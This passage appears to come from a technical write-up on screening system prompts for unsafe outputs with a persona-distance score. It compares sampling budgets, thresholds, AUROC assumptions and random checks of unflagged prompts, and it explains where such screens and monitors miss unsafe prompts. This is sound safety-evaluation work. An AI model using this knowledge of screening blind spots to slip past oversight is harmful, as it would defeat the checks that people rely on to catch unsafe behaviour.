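| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 7.5% of the flagged prompts are unsafe, so the tester should sample answers to a flagged prompt rather than reject it based on distance alone. At 300 answers per prompt, sampling only the flagged prompts takes 321,000 answers instead of the 3 million needed for all prompts, but it misses 20 unsafe prompts.

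The same 321,000 answers would also pay for about 32 answers from every prompt, which requires no persona distance. The table shows how many of the 100 unsafe prompts each approach would find, if they all had the same unsafe rate and the judge made no mistakes:

| Unsafe rate of each unsafe prompt | 32 answers from every prompt | 300 answers from flagged prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28 | 76 |
| 2% | 48 | 80 |
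| 5% | 81 | 80 |
| 10% | 97 | 80 |

Persona distance helps a lot with prompts that rarely produce unsafe answers, but when a prompt produces them more than about 5% of the time, sampling every prompt lightly works better. A sensible compromise is to take ten answers from every prompt first and then sample the flagged ones in depth. This adds 100,000 answers and raises the number of prompts found in the last row from 80 to about 93.

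The calculation assumes that the distance is equally good at flagging prompts with low and high unsafe rates. It may do worse on prompts that rarely elicit unsafe answers, where it is most needed. The assumed accuracy is also optimistic. If the scores of safe and unsafe prompts follow bell curves of equal width, catching 80% of unsafe prompts while wrongly flagging 10% of safe ones requires an AUROC of 0.93. No published persona distance has reached that level in predicting which unseen system prompts will lead to harmful answers.

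### Why unflagged prompts still need sampling

If the tester samples only flagged prompts, the distance will seem to have caught every unsafe prompt, because the 20 it missed are among the prompts the tester never sampled.

The share of unsafe prompts that a persona distance misses can also change when the prompts change. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of unsafe prompts in XSTest, but the same threshold caught only 19% to 34% of toxic prompts in OR-Bench. If a similar change cut the sensitivity of a persona distance from 80% to 25%, a tester would find about 25 of every 100 unsafe prompts instead of 80. A tester who didn't check any unflagged prompts might conclude that the new prompts were safer.

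A useful check requires a fairly large number of extra answers. Taking 300 answers from each of 500 randomly chosen unflagged prompts adds 150,000. In the example, these 500 prompts would contain about one unsafe prompt on average, with a 33% chance of containing none. If the tester finds none, the 95% upper limit on the share of unflagged prompts that are unsafe is about 0.6%, or 53 of 8,930, so the true sensitivity could be as low as 60%. Even with this check, the total of 471,000 answers is less than a sixth of the number needed to sample every prompt.

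The tester can learn more from a sample of the same size, 500 prompts, by drawing more of them from just below the threshold, where missed prompts are most likely. The tester then has to weight each result by the inverse of the prompt's chance of selection, so a prompt with a 10% chance counts as ten prompts and one with a 2% chance counts as fifty. Some of the sample should still come from the lowest scores, because a prompt like the careless one can be dangerous without resembling a malicious reference.

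### Setting the threshold

The right threshold depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted average of error rates on validation data. False alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless requests that resemble attacks 2. Those weights suit a monitor for a public chatbot, where attacks are rare and false alarms affect ordinary users. In a screen of system prompts, a false alarm only means sampling 300 more answers, so the tester can accept many more false alarms.

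The next table extends the example to other thresholds and adds a weaker score, again assuming bell curves of equal width:

| Safe prompts flagged | Answers sampled | Unsafe prompts flagged (AUROC 0.93) | Unsafe prompts flagged (AUROC 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 32,000 to 42,000 | 42 | 8 |
| 10% | 308,000 to 321,000 | 80 | 37 |
| 30% | 911,000 to 919,000 | 95 | 67 |

With the stronger score, raising the false alarm rate from 1% to 10% requires about 7,300 more answers for each additional unsafe prompt flagged. Going from 10% to 30% requires about 40,000 for each. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile only while finding another unsafe prompt justifies the extra answers. With the weaker score, flagging 10% of safe prompts works better than lightly sampling every prompt only when unsafe prompts elicit unsafe answers less than about 1.5% of the time.

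When only 1% of prompts are unsafe, the tester should sample those closest to the harmful reference, because nearly all the prompts near the median are safe. McKenzie and colleagues instead sent the cases closest to the median score for further checks. That suited their test set, where half the conversations were high-stakes and the two kinds overlapped most near the median.

Measuring the threshold's sensitivity on unseen personas takes many unsafe prompts. If the measured sensitivity is 80%, its standard error is about 9 percentage points with 20 unsafe prompts and 4 points with 100. If a new collection of prompts shifts all the scores, sampling a fixed share, such as the 10% closest to the reference, works better than a fixed cut-off because it uses only the ranking. But a fixed share will miss more unsafe prompts if the new collection contains many more of them than usual, so the tester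 should increase the share when the random check of unflagged prompts finds more unsafe ones than expected.
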